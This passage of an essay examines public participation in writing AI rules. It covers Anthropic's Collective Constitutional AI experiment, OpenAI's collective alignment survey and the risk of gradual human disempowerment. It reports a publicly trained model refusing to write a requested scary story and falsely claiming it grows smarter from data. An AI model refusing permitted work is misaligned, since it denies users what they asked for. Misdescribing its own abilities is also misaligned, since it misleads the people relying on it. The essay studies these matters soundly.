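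Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could stop it even if they noticed, because companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion, and countries that held back would lose ground to those that didn't. Schneier and Raghavan are more hopeful about public resistance because laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies, though usually after a lot of avoidable damage. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage.

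Governments could also tax AI and share the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. This may be too pessimistic. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, though it was already a democracy and still taxes its workers. These cases suggest that votes can protect people whose work isn't needed, as long as institutions are strong and many other people's work is still needed. Nobody knows whether votes would be enough if hardly anyone's work were needed.

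Another objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). The scenario doesn't require a sudden leap, but it does require AI to eventually outdo people at nearly everything. If progress stopped halfway, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Rising wages in the meantime wouldn't settle whether the forecast is right, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages grow at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

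They concede that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this outcome. Their suggestions include measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. Letting the public write an AI model's rules is a small experiment in the last of these.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

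In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public how an AI system should behave and trained a language model on the principles they collected. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first language model trained on principles from the public. They used Anthropic's existing method, Constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle, and these choices serve as ratings for training. The list of principles is called a constitution.

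The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who hadn't recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted junk answers. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

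To choose among these, Huang and colleagues used software to sort the participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, and multiplied the two probabilities. They took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The invented examples below assume that one group is exactly twice the size of the other.

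| Invented statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone together | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally popular in both groups | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Much more popular in the larger group | 95% | 70% | 87% | 0.67 | No |
| Opposed by 50 people, all in the smaller group | 100% | 85% | 95% | 0.85 | Yes |

The second statement has slightly more supporters overall than the first but fails because too few people in the smaller group agree with it.

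The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. About half of the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad. Its final principle is to choose the response that "most respects human autonomy".

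Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so they could attribute any systematic difference in behaviour to the principles.

| | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
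| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

Public input therefore reduced the model's ability little, if at all. The bias result is encouraging, especially since the improvement was relatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentions explicitly. Raters also compared the models for harmlessness, and the scores differed by 22 points, so raters would prefer one model about 53% of the time. It isn't clear which model did better, because the paper calls the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

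The models also responded differently to controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model said it had no view. However, the public model declined to give political opinions more often than the standard model, and its answers matched every political group's views slightly less well.

These tests don't show how closely either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

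Huang and colleagues also made many decisions themselves. They chose the population, the opening statements, the cut-off and the final wording, and gave every principle equal weight. They set the cut-off at 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought this made training more likely to work. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution could give the model that ability. This was reasonable on technical grounds, but it meant that participants could influence how the model talked and not which abilities Anthropic gave it. The researchers list these decisions and have published their data, so others can check how much each one mattered.

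### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

OpenAI consulted about as many people for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports that the participants came from 19 countries and about a third were in the US. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, but didn't propose rules. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec.

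People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this counts pairs of responses, chance would give 50%. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

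OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set the rest aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had no reason to think about, such as targeted political persuasion on a large scale. This is a good argument for some expert review, because someone who approves of one persuasive message isn't considering the effect of sending millions.

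It is harder to defend how the process gives the public the least influence over the rules that Ines can't change for herself. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher it comes in the Spec's hierarchy, where the rules that users can't override sit.

Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models on the constitution it published in January 2026, but its announcement mentions no public vote or survey. It hopes that an outside community will develop to criticise such documents. Askell and colleagues aim for value judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". But in Wall's view, comfort isn't enough if people had no say in the rules. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have meaningful authority to amend the document.

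The new constitution would also be harder to vote on. Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with long explanations of what Claude should consider, because rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. People can vote on a list line by line, but it is much less clear how they would vote on advice about weighing honesty against compassion.

People who seize power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Askell and colleagues worry that AI could make that cooperation unnecessary. The constitution therefore tells Claude to refuse to help with attempts to seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. That might help to stop a coup, but gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone attempting this, so there might be no such request for Claude to refuse.

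### Could participants know what a principle would do?

One of the public's principles favours the response that is "least scary". Whoever proposed it was probably thinking of menacing machines. But when Huang and colleagues asked the public model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the standard model wrote one. They link the refusal to that principle, though one answer isn't enough to prove the link.

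Another principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". The researchers asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public model claimed to become smarter the more data it saw, whereas the standard model explained that new information and experiences didn't change its responses. The principle rewards a model for sounding as if it learns, which is a poor indicator of whether it does. Several other principles in the public constitution favour honest responses, but the constitution has no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict.

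OpenAI's participants had the opposite problem. They could see the responses they were judging, but not the rules OpenAI would draw from their rankings, and the company didn't check its final proposals with them. A better process might let people vote on principles, read answers from a model trained on them, and then vote again. Like Wiener's translation expert, they may recognise a bad result they couldn't have predicted. A second vote would take more time and another round of training, but it would probably have caught the missing horror story.

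### Whose disagreements disappear?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the collective process involves a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues' scoring method is stricter than a simple majority, since a principle has to be popular in both groups. This protects a minority large enough to form most of a group, but not a smaller minority. For example, if the statement in the table above called for concise answers and its 50 opponents were people who need long, detailed explanations, it would still pass easily.

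A majority may still look after a minority, as the principle on disability suggests. But we can't tell from the paper whether any demographic group lost out, because the researchers chose not to break down the votes by group, partly for privacy. The survey company's tools also didn't let them balance the sample by race.

Filtering for consensus also gives the public the least influence over the questions it disagrees on most. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups disagreed about both, so neither entered the constitution. The model will still get questions where the two values conflict, and its answers will then depend on the rest of its training, which the company controls.

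OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests it might offer several, reflecting different values. This would help people whose disagreements concern only their own conversations. It would do little for Ines if her brother chose a default that always took his side, because his choice would affect her too.

### Expertise and power

Schneier and Raghavan argue that the rules shouldn't be left to experts, even if participants can't predict what a principle will do. They say technical knowledge has never been a condition for helping to decide what a society should be like. People don't need to study molecular biology to have a view on drug prices, or nuclear physics to vote on where a power plant goes.

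This seems right about aims. An engineer knows better than Ines how to make a model more cautious, but not how cautious it should be with her. Many choices involve both questions, which is a reason to let citizens consult experts rather than leave them out. On this view, the filter in the 2023 experiment is a problem. It may have improved the answers, but people who have never discussed AI still have to live with AI.

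Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a direct democracy might serve people badly in the long run if AI increasingly shaped the culture in which they formed their opinions. People who talk to an assistant every day may come to like its habits and then vote to keep them.

Both consultations had some effect, but neither group of participants could insist on a result. Participants in the 2023 experiment read that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", and they shaped an experimental model. OpenAI changed its Spec in response to its own survey. In a later account of the Spec, OpenAI describes collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used", which is a lot to expect from a survey whose results the company can reject. A consultation could also please people without giving them control, as the placebo settings did in Vaccaro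 and colleagues' experiment.

A good test would be a case in which the public clearly wanted something the company didn't. We can infer little from an 80% rate of agreement about what would happen then. A company could commit in advance to adopting any proposal above a certain level of support, or to publishing its reasons for refusing. It could keep a narrow right to reject dangerous proposals, so that it wouldn't have to put a badly worded principle into every copy of the model. Big customers can impose conditions without such a promise, as New York's schools did with AI features.

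Even a binding public constitution would address only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to a company's organisational and governance decisions. One of the public's principles is to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". A model could follow this principle in every conversation and still take over the work of all the country's trainee accountants.
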